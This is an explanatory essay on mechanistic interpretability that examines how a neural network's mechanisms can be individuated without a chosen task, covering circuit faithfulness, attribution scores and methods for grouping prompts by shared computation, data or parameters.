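# What Counts as One Mechanism in a Neural Network When No Behaviour Defines It

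## How a chosen task marks off a mechanism, and what can replace it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training produces the network's internal procedures through many small numerical adjustments, without anyone writing them, so researchers have to work out afterwards which parts do what. Here, a "mechanism" is a part of the network's learned computation that an explanation treats as one unit. Individuation, a term from philosophy, is the problem of deciding where one mechanism stops and the next begins, and when two count as the same.

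A network's visible architecture does not show where one mechanism ends and another begins. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, that larger units called attention heads do the same, and that some representations spread over several layers. Most researchers therefore choose something the network can do, such as adding two numbers, and define the mechanism as whatever in the network produces that behaviour. Task-agnostic discovery, which means searching a network for mechanisms without first choosing a behaviour to explain, needs another way to separate them.

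### Parameters, circuits and faithfulness

A language model takes in a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and most of them sit in large matrices. The loss measures how badly the model predicted the token that actually came next, and training lowers it by changing the parameters little by little. The gradient of an example is the direction in which all the parameters together would move to reduce the loss on that example. (Strictly, this is the negative of the gradient, but the sign does not matter here.) Two examples with similar gradients would change the network in much the same way.

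Nearly all current language models are transformers. Their main components are attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Every component takes its input from a shared channel, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. Any component can therefore influence any later one, so researchers draw the model as a graph that connects each component to every later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 such connections in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research.

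A circuit is a subgraph of these components and connections that reproduces the network's behaviour on some set of inputs. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it, which means overwriting the signals there with values that carry no information about the input being tested. Some use zeros, some use an average over many prompts, and Hanna and colleagues use values from a second, "corrupted" prompt. In their subject–verb agreement example, a model should predict "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" and "is" after "The key on the cabinet". They run the model on the first sentence but give every connection outside the circuit its value from the second. If the model still gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the circuit suffices for the behaviour.

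Finding the circuit in the first place by ablating tens of thousands of connections one at a time is slow, so researchers estimate the effects instead. The estimate for one connection on one prompt is its attribution score:

score = (z′ − z) · ∇L

Here z is the sending component's output on the clean prompt, z′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∇L describes how the loss responds to small changes in the receiving component's input. (This gradient is taken with respect to the signals passing through the network on one prompt, whereas the gradient of an example is taken with respect to the weights.) A handful of runs through the model is enough to score every connection. Hanna and colleagues also improved the estimate by averaging ∇L over several points between the two prompts, because the gradient can be near zero at the clean prompt even when the connection matters.

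Faithfulness puts a number on how much of the full network's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is disabled. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use the formula

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the metric, for instance the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is", N is the full network, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. Suppose the full network has a margin of 4, the ablated network −1 and the circuit 3. Then faithfulness is (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full network on this metric, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. Values above 1 occur too, when a circuit leaves out components that were working against the right answer. Whether such components belong to the mechanism is already a question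 of individuation, and Mueller and colleagues note that researchers have answered it both ways. Some look only for parts that help with the task, and others for every part that affects it.

### What the ordinary workflow settles in advance

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, described the procedure that circuit researchers had been following. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset of prompts that elicits it, and a metric. They decide how fine the graph should be, for example whether its nodes are whole attention heads or individual neurons. Then they repeatedly ablate parts of the graph and discard whatever they can without hurting the metric. One of the paper's examples uses prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with 18 or a higher number. The metric is the probability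 of the valid end years minus that of the invalid ones. In the corrupted prompts, the opening year ends in 01, which rules out almost no end years. On this task, the paper's algorithm kept 68 of roughly 32,000 connections.

The corrupted prompt helps determine which parts of the network count as the circuit. If a connection carries the same signal on both prompts, z′ − z is zero and so is its score. In the agreement example, whatever GPT-2 small does to establish that a verb should come next, it presumably does for both "keys" and "key". This machinery is therefore left out of the circuit, even though the circuit could not work without it. The ablation leaves it running because the values swapped in equal the values taken out. Replacing those values with zeros would break it, so the circuit would have to include it. When Conmy and colleagues tested their algorithm on two tiny transformers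 that implement known programs, it recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros but did poorly with swapped-in values.

Mueller and colleagues say that the corrupted input largely defines the task. In indirect object identification, a model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the researcher is studying how the model picks Mary over a random name, rather than how it produces "Mary" at all.

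*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers compute attribution scores separately for every prompt in a dataset, average them, rank the connections, and keep the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target faithfulness, usually 0.8 or more. This procedure can return only one circuit per dataset, so if the model handles half the prompts by one route and half by another (Rai and colleagues have evidence that this happens), the average merges the routes. Researchers who treat the prompts as a single task have therefore in effect assumed that a single mechanism handles them.

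There are decent reasons to start from a chosen task. Conmy and colleagues argue that a clearly defined behaviour gives a circuit that people can interpret, while a vague one gives a jumble of several circuits. They also considered it intractable to reverse-engineer everything a language model does. But people who start from a task find only what they thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues list the reliance on human-defined tasks as a weakness of the whole approach, and suggest that it might be worth learning the division into tasks from the network instead. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) makes the same complaint about methods that trace a named behaviour back to training documents. Rosser's own search named no behaviour, and among other things it found a model's habit of replying "Please provide the input" to instructions that lacked content, which few people would have thought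 to write a dataset for.

### What goes missing without a behaviour

Without a chosen behaviour, researchers lose the metric, the corrupted prompts and the boundary of the dataset. The metric is the easiest to replace, because researchers can compute the next-token loss, or the difference between the output probabilities of the full and ablated networks, for any input. Zeros or averages can replace the activations from corrupted prompts, with the consequences just described.

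The boundary of the dataset is harder to replace. A task determines which prompts a researcher averages over, and faithfulness is measured on those prompts. Without a task, someone has to decide which inputs belong together before a score for the group means anything. The researcher also loses the description of what the mechanism does. On the view that a mechanism is defined by what it does, a set of connections with no particular function may not be a mechanism at all.

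An input may also belong to more than one group. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that networks learn indivisible units of skill, called quanta, each of which a network either has or has not learned. If a prediction depends on a single quantum, its loss should drop abruptly at the model size where that quantum first appears. They found such predictions in a family of language models of increasing size, but for most tokens the loss improved at several sizes, which under their hypothesis means that several quanta contribute. If so, sorting predictions into groups is at best a rough guide to the mechanisms behind them.

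### Three criteria

The shared-computation criterion groups inputs whose outputs come from the same components and connections. A researcher computes attribution scores for each prompt, as in the ordinary workflow, but compares them across prompts before averaging. Prompts with similar lists of important connections go in the same group. The criterion is based only on how the trained network runs and doesn't take into account how it developed during training.

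Abilities can be grouped by shared data, so that those taught by the same training examples belong together. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, formally define a skill as a unit of behaviour with an associated body of data, such that training on some of that data improves the model, on average, on the rest. They acknowledge that the definition is flexible. Writing questions in Spanish about a subset of Wikipedia articles counts as one skill, and predicting the next token of tax court rulings counts as another, so the definition doesn't settle how finely to divide abilities. A training example can also teach more than one ability. *Uncovering Intrinsic Capabilities* (2025), on choosing training data for models that handle images and text, therefore lets a sample count towards several capabilities.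 Rosser likewise breaks the gradient of each document into a few directions from a set of 500 instead of assigning it to a single group.

Inputs can be grouped by shared parameters, meaning that their outputs depend on the same weights or directions in weight space. All the parameters of a network can be written as one long vector, and a direction in weight space is a way of changing many of them together. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. Neurons in several layers may implement the fact, but Braun and colleagues argue that a single vector in parameter space holds it. Changing the parameters along that vector changes the output when the network uses the fact, but when it doesn't, they can be set to zero along that vector without affecting the output.

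A full-length vector for every mechanism would take far too much memory, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, work with smaller pieces. They write each weight matrix W as a sum

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-one matrix, which responds to one direction v in its input and produces output along one direction u. If the input has nothing along v, the output is zero. Bushnaq and colleagues call each term a subcomponent, and a group of subcomponents that acts as one mechanism a component. (Elsewhere, "component" means a head or an MLP block.) A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns. They state openly that the approach assumes a network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, since otherwise there would be nothing to separate.

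### Four relations between mechanisms

Two mechanisms are separate if they have no parts in common. They are nested if one lies inside the other. They overlap if they share some parts but each also has parts of its own. They are compositional if one uses the output of the other.

Overlap is common when the parts are large. According to *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), most of the heads that copy the right name into the answer in indirect object identification also copy the right colour word in a task about coloured objects. Indirect object identification is also an example of composition. In GPT-2 small, one group of heads works out which name to avoid, and later heads use that result to select the answer.

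These relations can be hard to tell apart. A transfer test checks whether a circuit found on one set of inputs also reproduces the network's behaviour on another. Rai and colleagues point out that when the test succeeds in only one direction, the two mechanisms may be nested or may only overlap. One ability can also help a network learn another without supplying any input to it, which can be mistaken for composition. Chen and colleagues found that a small model learned the ones digit of a sum in 32% fewer steps when it was also trained on the tens digit, although the ones digit requires no information from the tens.

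### Four prompts and three pairings

The criteria can conflict completely. Suppose a small network handles four kinds of prompt, A, B, C and D. A and B are English sentences, and C and D are French. A and D need a plural verb, and B and C need a past-tense verb.

A large component P sends its output to two later components, Q, which acts only on English text, and R, which acts only on French. P contains two rank-one pieces. One, of strength a, responds to plural subjects, and the other, of strength b, responds to signs of past time. Q has a weight q₁ that turns the plural signal into an English verb form and a weight q₂ that does the same for the past signal. R has corresponding weights r₁ and r₂ for French. The training data consists of two textbooks, the first with exercises on English plurals and the French past tense, the second with exercises on the English past tense and French plurals.

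| Prompt | Connection | Textbook | Direction in P | Strength of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: English plural | P to Q | first | plural | a × q₁ |
| B: English past | P to Q | second | past | b × q₂ |
| C: French past | P to R | first | past | b × r₂ |
| D: French plural | P to R | second | plural | a × r₁ |

Cutting the connection from P to Q makes the network fail on A and B. Leaving the first textbook out of training keeps q₁ and r₂ at zero, so the network fails on A and C. Setting a to zero makes it fail on A and D. Shared computation therefore pairs A with B and C with D, shared data pairs A with C and B with D, and shared parameters pair A with D and B with C. The three criteria give all three possible ways of dividing A, B, C and D into pairs, even though none of the experiments contains a mistake.

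This is possible because P is large. A connection in the graph stands for everything one component passes to another, which is a long list of numbers (768 at each position in GPT-2 small) with room for many directions. A and B use the same connection but different directions within it. A and D use the same piece of P, but its effect leaves through different connections depending on the language. Grouping by textbook matches neither of these groupings, because each textbook trains one weight in Q and one in R.

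How gradients group the prompts depends on whether they are taken per prompt or per textbook. If all six weights equal 1, and we ignore whatever switches Q and R on, the gradients of A and D have a cosine similarity of 0.5, since they share a and differ in the other weight. The gradients of A and B have a similarity of 0, as do those of A and C. A method that compares the gradients of single prompts would therefore recover the grammatical pairs. But a researcher who takes one gradient per textbook combines A and C before comparing anything.

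Real networks have the property that the example depends on. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, explain that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so two tasks that rely on different features in the same head or MLP block will inevitably share that component. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a decomposition of each of GPT-2 small's 72 weight matrices into 6,144 pieces, with distinct pieces inside single attention heads and links between pieces in different heads. In the attention layers of the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a piece typically spans several heads.

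Drawing the graph more finely stops A and B from being grouped by shared computation, but it leaves no other pair grouped either. If the two pieces of P become separate nodes, the invented network has four connections instead of two, and each prompt uses its own. Li and Subramani found something similar across six tasks and five models. With heads and MLP blocks as the parts, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With single neurons the difference was 29.4 points, so those circuits were specific to their tasks. But the finer circuits hardly recurred from one prompt to the next. Parts that appeared in at least half of a task's prompts made up 88.6% of a typical prompt's circuit at the coarse level and 3.9% at the level of neurons.

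## One task, several mechanisms: grouping prompts by shared computation

Averaging returns one circuit per dataset. To test how much this can hide, Rai and colleagues ran the ordinary procedure on datasets they had built from two unrelated tasks. They then looked for the same problem within single tasks and tried to fix it by grouping the prompts before searching for circuits.

They used four tasks. Indirect object identification uses the sentences about Mary and John. In entity binding, the prompt lists objects and their containers, and the model has to name the object in a given container, as in "The coin is in box K, the hat is in box M. Box K contains the". Arithmetic uses sums such as "10 + 50 =". In sequence completion, the model continues a list of names that appeared earlier in the prompt. Of the three models, only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could do all four tasks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct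 was too poor at arithmetic, and GPT-2 small could do only indirect object identification and sequence completion.

### A circuit found on two tasks at once

For each pair of tasks, Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit on 600 prompts from one task, on 600 from the other, and on 600 drawn half from each. Every circuit kept the top-ranked 5% of the model's connections. They then measured its faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task. For arithmetic and entity binding in Llama, they found:

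| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A negative score means the circuit does worse than a network with everything ablated. Each task's own circuit is nearly useless for the other task, so by the transfer test the two circuits are different mechanisms. Yet the circuit from the mixture is about as faithful to each task as that task's own circuit. Someone who saw only the mixture's circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

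Averaging explains how this can happen. Suppose a connection scores 0.8 on every arithmetic prompt and 0 on every entity-binding prompt. Its average over the mixture is 0.4, still far above that of a connection that scores 0.1 on every prompt. Important connections from both tasks therefore reach the top 5%. The mixed circuit fits this account. Of its connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

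All three circuits have the same number of connections, so the mixed one contains only 43% of the arithmetic circuit (28% plus 15%), yet it reaches the same 0.92 on arithmetic. More than half of the arithmetic circuit was apparently dispensable, which left room for a second mechanism. The 28% in both circuits need not reflect a common method either, since it may consist of parts that every task needs. Li and Subramani found 17 components shared by the circuits of six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, and these may be parts of that kind. Fourteen were MLP blocks, and one of the three attention heads mostly attended to the token that marks the beginning of the text.

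The other pairs gave similar results. Across ten combinations of model and task pair, every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, while single-task circuits tested on the other task in the pair scored below 0.30 in 13 of 20 cases. In GPT-2 small, the sequence-completion circuit scored −0.47 on indirect object identification, while the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. The mixture can be uneven. Once indirect object identification made up 30% of the prompts in GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of that task's own circuit.

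Sometimes a search on mixed prompts in effect picks one task instead. When Rai and colleagues used attribution scores that take less compute because they don't average the gradient over several points, the circuit found from the mixture of arithmetic and entity-binding prompts scored 0.71 on arithmetic and only 0.08 on entity binding. They conclude only that a search can merge two mechanisms without the faithfulness score showing it, which is enough to rule out high faithfulness as evidence that there is just one.

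### Variants of a single task

Prompts under one sensible label may also rely on different mechanisms. This possibility is more worrying than mixing arithmetic with entity binding, which nobody would knowingly treat as one task. To look for it, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. The variants differ in complexity (two people or three, two boxes or eight), syntax (active or passive, which name comes first), or vocabulary (names like "Mary" or labels like "Person X"). They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants that differed in only one of these ways.

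A circuit found on variant i fails to transfer to variant j if it does clearly worse there than j's own circuit:

shortfall = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

Here f is faithfulness, C is the circuit found on a variant and D is that variant's test prompts. Some shortfall will arise by chance, because 200 test prompts are only a sample. To estimate how much, Rai and colleagues repeatedly resampled each test set at random from its own prompts and recorded how much the same circuit's score differed between two resamples. A transfer counts as a failure only if the shortfall exceeds the 95th percentile of these differences, typically 5.6 percentage points.

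| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The circuits transfer in both directions in fewer than a third of the 136 pairs. Entity binding supplies 101 of those pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Among the other 35 pairs, 15 transfer both ways. A circuit can also fail to transfer because of a very small loss. The limit for arithmetic was only 1 to 3 points, and no arithmetic circuit lost more than about 3 points on another variant, so the two arithmetic pairs that transfer only one way are hardly evidence of separate mechanisms.

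Rai and colleagues put most weight on the seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers. Three of these, one in each model, involve the change from names to letter labels in indirect object identification. A fourth, in Llama, compares prompts with three people against prompts with a distracting extra sentence. The other three come from entity binding and involve the position of the box that the question is about. Even this evidence is uneven, because in three of the seven pairs one of the two failures exceeds the limit by 2 points or less.

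Comparing the circuits' connections adds little. Rai and colleagues measured overlap by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that transfer neither way, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts overlap by only 0.58. Most circuits for different variants therefore differ only slightly more than two circuits for the same variant.

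### What a one-way transfer leaves open

In the position variants of entity binding, every prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes. In P1 the question is about the first box, in P8 about the last. Qwen's circuits for these two variants gave the following scores:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on P1 | Faithfulness on P8 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| P8 | 1.22 | 0.93 |

The P8 circuit works on both variants, but the P1 circuit works only on its own. One explanation is that answering questions about the first box requires a set of connections K, and answering questions about the last box requires K plus another set, B. The P8 circuit would then contain all the connections required for either question, while the P1 circuit would lack B.

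Partial overlap can produce the same table. Suppose the model uses K and A for the first box, and K and B for the last. The P8 circuit lacks A, but it may still answer questions about the first box correctly, either because K contributes most to the answer or because B happens to give the right answer too. Faithfulness depends only on the output, so we can't use it to tell whether the circuit reaches the answer the way the full model does.

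Comparing the lists of connections doesn't settle the matter, because both circuits contain exactly 5% of the model's connections, so neither can lie inside the other unless they are identical. Their Jaccard overlap is 0.41, which for circuits of equal size means that about 58% of each one's connections are also in the other. The remaining 42% of the P1 circuit could be unnecessary connections included only to fill the 5% quota, in which case the mechanisms may be nested, or they could be connections that the model uses only for the first box. A researcher could ablate them in the full model and check whether its answers about the first box get worse, although other connections that can do the same job could hide the effect.

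A third possibility is that one of the circuits is poor. Qwen's circuit for lists of three boxes scores 0.41 on its own test prompts, while the circuit for lists of eight scores 1.55 on the same prompts. The eight-box circuit also beats the dedicated circuit on every other shorter list. Longer lists may require everything that shorter lists do and more, as nesting would predict, or they may just produce a better ranking of the connections.

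The boundary between these variants is also gradual. Circuits for neighbouring positions overlap by 0.60 to 0.76, and the overlap shrinks steadily as the distance between positions grows. If P1 and P8 use different mechanisms, it's hard to say at which position one replaces the other.

### Sorting the prompts first

Rai and colleagues' remedy is to divide the prompts into groups and run the usual circuit search on each group. They call the general idea data-driven circuit discovery, and their particular version of it DCD-Cluster. It applies the shared-computation criterion directly, in five steps:

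1. Compute an attribution score for every connection on every prompt. Each prompt now has a list of roughly ten thousand numbers in GPT-2 small, or a million in Llama.
2. Turn each list into ones and zeros (binarisation). Rank the connections by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, and mark with a one the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total. All the others get a zero.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the prompts differ most and records only each prompt's position along them.
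4. Choose a number of groups, K.
5. Form the groups with k-means. This algorithm places K centres among the prompts, assigns each prompt to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

Binarisation prevents a few very large scores from dominating the comparison, but it discards information. A connection that pushes towards the right answer on one prompt and against it on another gets the same value for both.

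For step 4, Rai and colleagues used the gap statistic when they mixed whole tasks. Let W(K) be the total squared distance between the prompts and the centres of their groups. W(K) tends to fall as K grows, even in data with no groups at all, so a low value proves nothing by itself. The gap statistic therefore compares it with the value for featureless data. Rai and colleagues generated 20 artificial datasets by scattering points evenly over the range that the real prompts occupied, clustered them in the same way, and computed

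Gap(K) = average of log W(K) over the artificial datasets − log W(K) for the real prompts

A large gap means that K groups fit the real prompts much better than they fit an even scatter. Suppose W is 40, 10 and 9 for two, three and four groups of real prompts, and 60, 45 and 36 for the artificial data. With natural logarithms, the gaps are 0.41, 1.50 and 1.39. The third group captures real structure, and the fourth helps less than it would in an even scatter. The rule selects the smallest K whose gap is at least the next gap minus a margin for random variation among the artificial datasets. Here that gives K = 3.

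Rai and colleagues searched only from K = 2 to K = 20, where K is the number of groups, so they could not have concluded from this procedure that a dataset involves a single mechanism.

### Where the groups beat random splits

As a baseline, Rai and colleagues randomly divided the same prompts into the same number of groups of the same sizes. DCD-Cluster did much better than this baseline on mixtures of whole tasks. In GPT-2 small, it sorted a mixture of two tasks, with three variants of each, into seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. Circuits found on the sequence-completion groups were highly faithful on sequence completion, but their faithfulness was close to zero on almost every prompt from the other task. Circuits found on the other task's groups showed the reverse pattern. Circuits from the random groups worked on both tasks, as the mixing experiment would suggest.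 In Qwen and Llama, too, each DCD-Cluster group contained prompts from only one task.

This is a fairly easy test, since sums and sentences about Mary and John also look very different as text. Within a single task the results are weaker, and the gap statistic no longer selected a useful number of groups. On mixtures of only two or three variants, it selected a median of ten groups, with each variant scattered over several of them. On a mixture of ten entity-binding variants in Llama, it selected two. Rai and colleagues therefore set K by hand to the number of variants. The algorithm still grouped the prompts without variant labels, but nobody would know the number of variants in a search without a chosen task.

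With that help, DCD-Cluster separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit works on the other. All the prompts for indirect object identification, and 87–99% of those for entity binding, fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% expected by chance. The groups' circuits separated the variants less clearly. In four of the seven pairs, circuits from different groups covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker version of this pattern. Random splits also produced such a pattern in two of the seven pairs. For the other 129 pairs, DCD-Cluster was not consistently better than random.

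The algorithm doesn't group prompts by wording alone. In both larger models, it failed to separate entity-binding prompts with commas from those with full stops. But it can also separate prompts whose circuits are interchangeable. In Llama, it perfectly divided sums written in symbols from sums written in words, though each group's circuit loses at most 3 points on the other's prompts. The results therefore support treating the groups only as hypotheses about mechanisms, to be tested afterwards, as Rai and colleagues do.

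The hypotheses also depend on how one computes the scores. Li and Subramani found that the circuits two attribution methods produced for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, while the circuits one of those methods produced for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. So changing the method altered a circuit more than changing the task did. Their high figure for how often components recur within a task also depends on counting any component that appears in the circuits for at least half of the prompts. Components shared by all the prompts make up only 38.5% of a prompt's circuit on average.

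### The same head with different inputs

Scores for whole connections can't separate prompts like A and B in the invented network, which send different information along the same connection. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a separate circuit for each prompt and record what passes along its connections. They start from the heads that affect the answer and ask why each one attended to a particular word. They break the outputs of earlier components into single directions that the head can respond to, and remove the most influential ones until its attention to that word falls below a threshold. The removed directions are the signals that caused the head to attend there. They then repeat the process for the heads that sent those signals.

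Two prompts count as similar if their circuits share many pairs of connection and direction. Prompts for indirect object identification grouped differently in two models of similar size. In GPT-2 small, they fell into two groups according to which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small groups according to the wording of the sentence.

The comparison in GPT-2 small also helps explain a result of Rai and colleagues. The circuit found on prompts where the answer is the first name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave", scores only 0.52 on prompts where the answer is the second name. The circuit found on those prompts scores 0.85 on them, and it also works when the answer is the first name. Franco and colleagues found that the same head copies the answer into the output for both orders, but that it receives markedly different signals. When the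 answer is the second name, several earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and the copying head uses that mark to find the answer. When the answer comes first, there is no such mark, and the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. Their method also doesn't trace what led an MLP block to send a signal.

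Prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese showed a similar pattern in a multilingual model. They used many of the same components, but their circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then, within each order, by language. Whether a Spanish and an English prompt share a mechanism therefore depends on whether we compare the components or the signals between them.

### Several mechanisms on one prompt

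DCD-Cluster puts every prompt in exactly one group, which can't be right if a model uses several mechanisms on the same prompt. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) show in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models do this in entity binding, and they distinguish three mechanisms for finding the answer. The positional mechanism uses the relevant pair's place in the list. The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question to find the word paired with it. The reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer word.

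To tell the mechanisms apart, they ran a model on two prompts and copied its internal state from the last word of one prompt to the last word of the other, at the stage just before the model retrieves the answer. In the prompt that received the state, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is about Tim. In the other prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is about Ann. If the copied state holds a position, the model should now answer "jam", because Ann came second in her list and jam is second in this one. If it holds the word "Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it holds a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie".

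With lists of twenty, position alone controlled the answer near the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. The positional signal was blurred there and often pointed to a neighbouring pair, while the other two mechanisms gave sharper signals. Of those two, the reflexive mechanism dominated when the question's answer came first in its clause, and the lexical mechanism dominated when it came last.

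The mechanisms also added to and suppressed one another on the same prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues predicted the model's output probabilities with a formula that sums a contribution from each mechanism. The predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the real probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly below the 0.50 scored by giving every answer the same probability. The broad pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

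This could partly explain the results for the position variants. In Qwen, transfer failed in both directions between the last box and each of the third and fourth, where one would expect a different mix of mechanisms from the last. But it doesn't explain the failure between the first and last boxes in Llama, since position should dominate at both ends of the list. If the mix changes gradually along the list, sharp groups of prompts are the wrong way to describe it, however well one chooses K.

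One prompt can also lead to many different answers. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 questions and grouped the answers to each question. They described each answer by its meaning and by its attributions, which here estimate how much the model's internal features of the question contributed to the words of the answer. Answers with similar meanings sometimes had quite different attributions, and the reverse. Cho and colleagues therefore chose groups that minimise

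H + β[γ · D(meaning) + (1 − γ) · D(attribution)]

H is larger when the answers are spread over more groups, and each D measures how much the answers within a group differ. A higher β favours finer groups, and γ sets how much meaning counts relative to attribution.

For a question about who sang a certain song, raising β from 0.5 to 0.75 to 1 increased the number of groups from three to five to nine. The three groups at β = 0.5 differed in answer style, such as whether the answer elaborated on the members of a band. The singers named within each group varied widely, and many were invented. A researcher who had started from the task of recalling the singer would probably have treated the differences in style as noise.

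Cho and colleagues also tested whether the groups reflect anything that affects the output. They strengthened or weakened the most important features of one representative answer in each group and measured whether the model came to favour other answers from that group. The strength of the intervention correlated modestly with the change in preference, at 0.20 to 0.35 depending on the settings. The correlation was 0.10 to 0.22 when the features came from a randomly chosen answer in the same group, and close to zero when the groups were based on meaning alone.

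## Different circuits that compute the same thing

Rai and colleagues got noticeably different circuits even when they searched twice on the same kind of prompt, so two circuits can differ without being two mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested how much circuits can differ in this way. They varied only how common the words in the prompt were, kept the rule the model had to follow the same, and checked whether the resulting circuits do different things.

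### Copying common and rare words

In their task, a prompt consists of five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should predict the sixth word next. Since the words are random, it can do this only by finding the earlier occurrence of the five words and copying the word that followed them. In the corrupted prompt, other random words replace the repeated five, so there is nothing to match.

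Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the Pile, the training text of the Pythia language models. Within a band, the most common word is about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. To limit other differences, they used only lower-case whole words and gave every band the same mix of word lengths, which left 703 words per band. A fifth condition, the control, draws on all four bands in proportion to frequency. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The four larger models copy correctly at least 92.9% of the time in every band. The smallest does so only 30–67% of the time, so its results are less reliable.

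To find the circuits, they used the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, which removes each connection if doing so changes the output probabilities by less than a threshold. They set one threshold per model on the control condition and ran three searches per condition, each with freshly sampled words. Across five models and five conditions, this produced 75 circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own condition.

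| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

The average circuit does almost as well on the other conditions as on its own, though the lists of connections alone could suggest that the models have separate machinery for rare and common words. In all five models, circuits from the same band overlap more than circuits from different bands, by more than chance would explain. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words are also bigger. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between the circuits' connections and their performance "phantom specialization".

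### Why repeated searches disagree

Most of the variation between circuits is unrelated to frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three searches on the same frequency band. Yet a circuit from one search was about as accurate on another search's test prompts as on those from its own search (the ratio of the two accuracies was between 0.99 and 1.02 in every model).

Redundancy in the network would produce this pattern. Suppose either of two connections, X and Y, can carry a signal. If the algorithm tries removing X first, it succeeds because Y still carries the signal, and it then has to keep Y. If it tries Y first, it keeps X instead. The two resulting circuits work equally well, though one contains Y and the other contains X. Small differences in the measured effects can also change which connection the algorithm keeps. Consistent with this, an independent attribution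 method ranked most of the connections that appeared in only one condition's circuits near or beyond the cut-off for inclusion.

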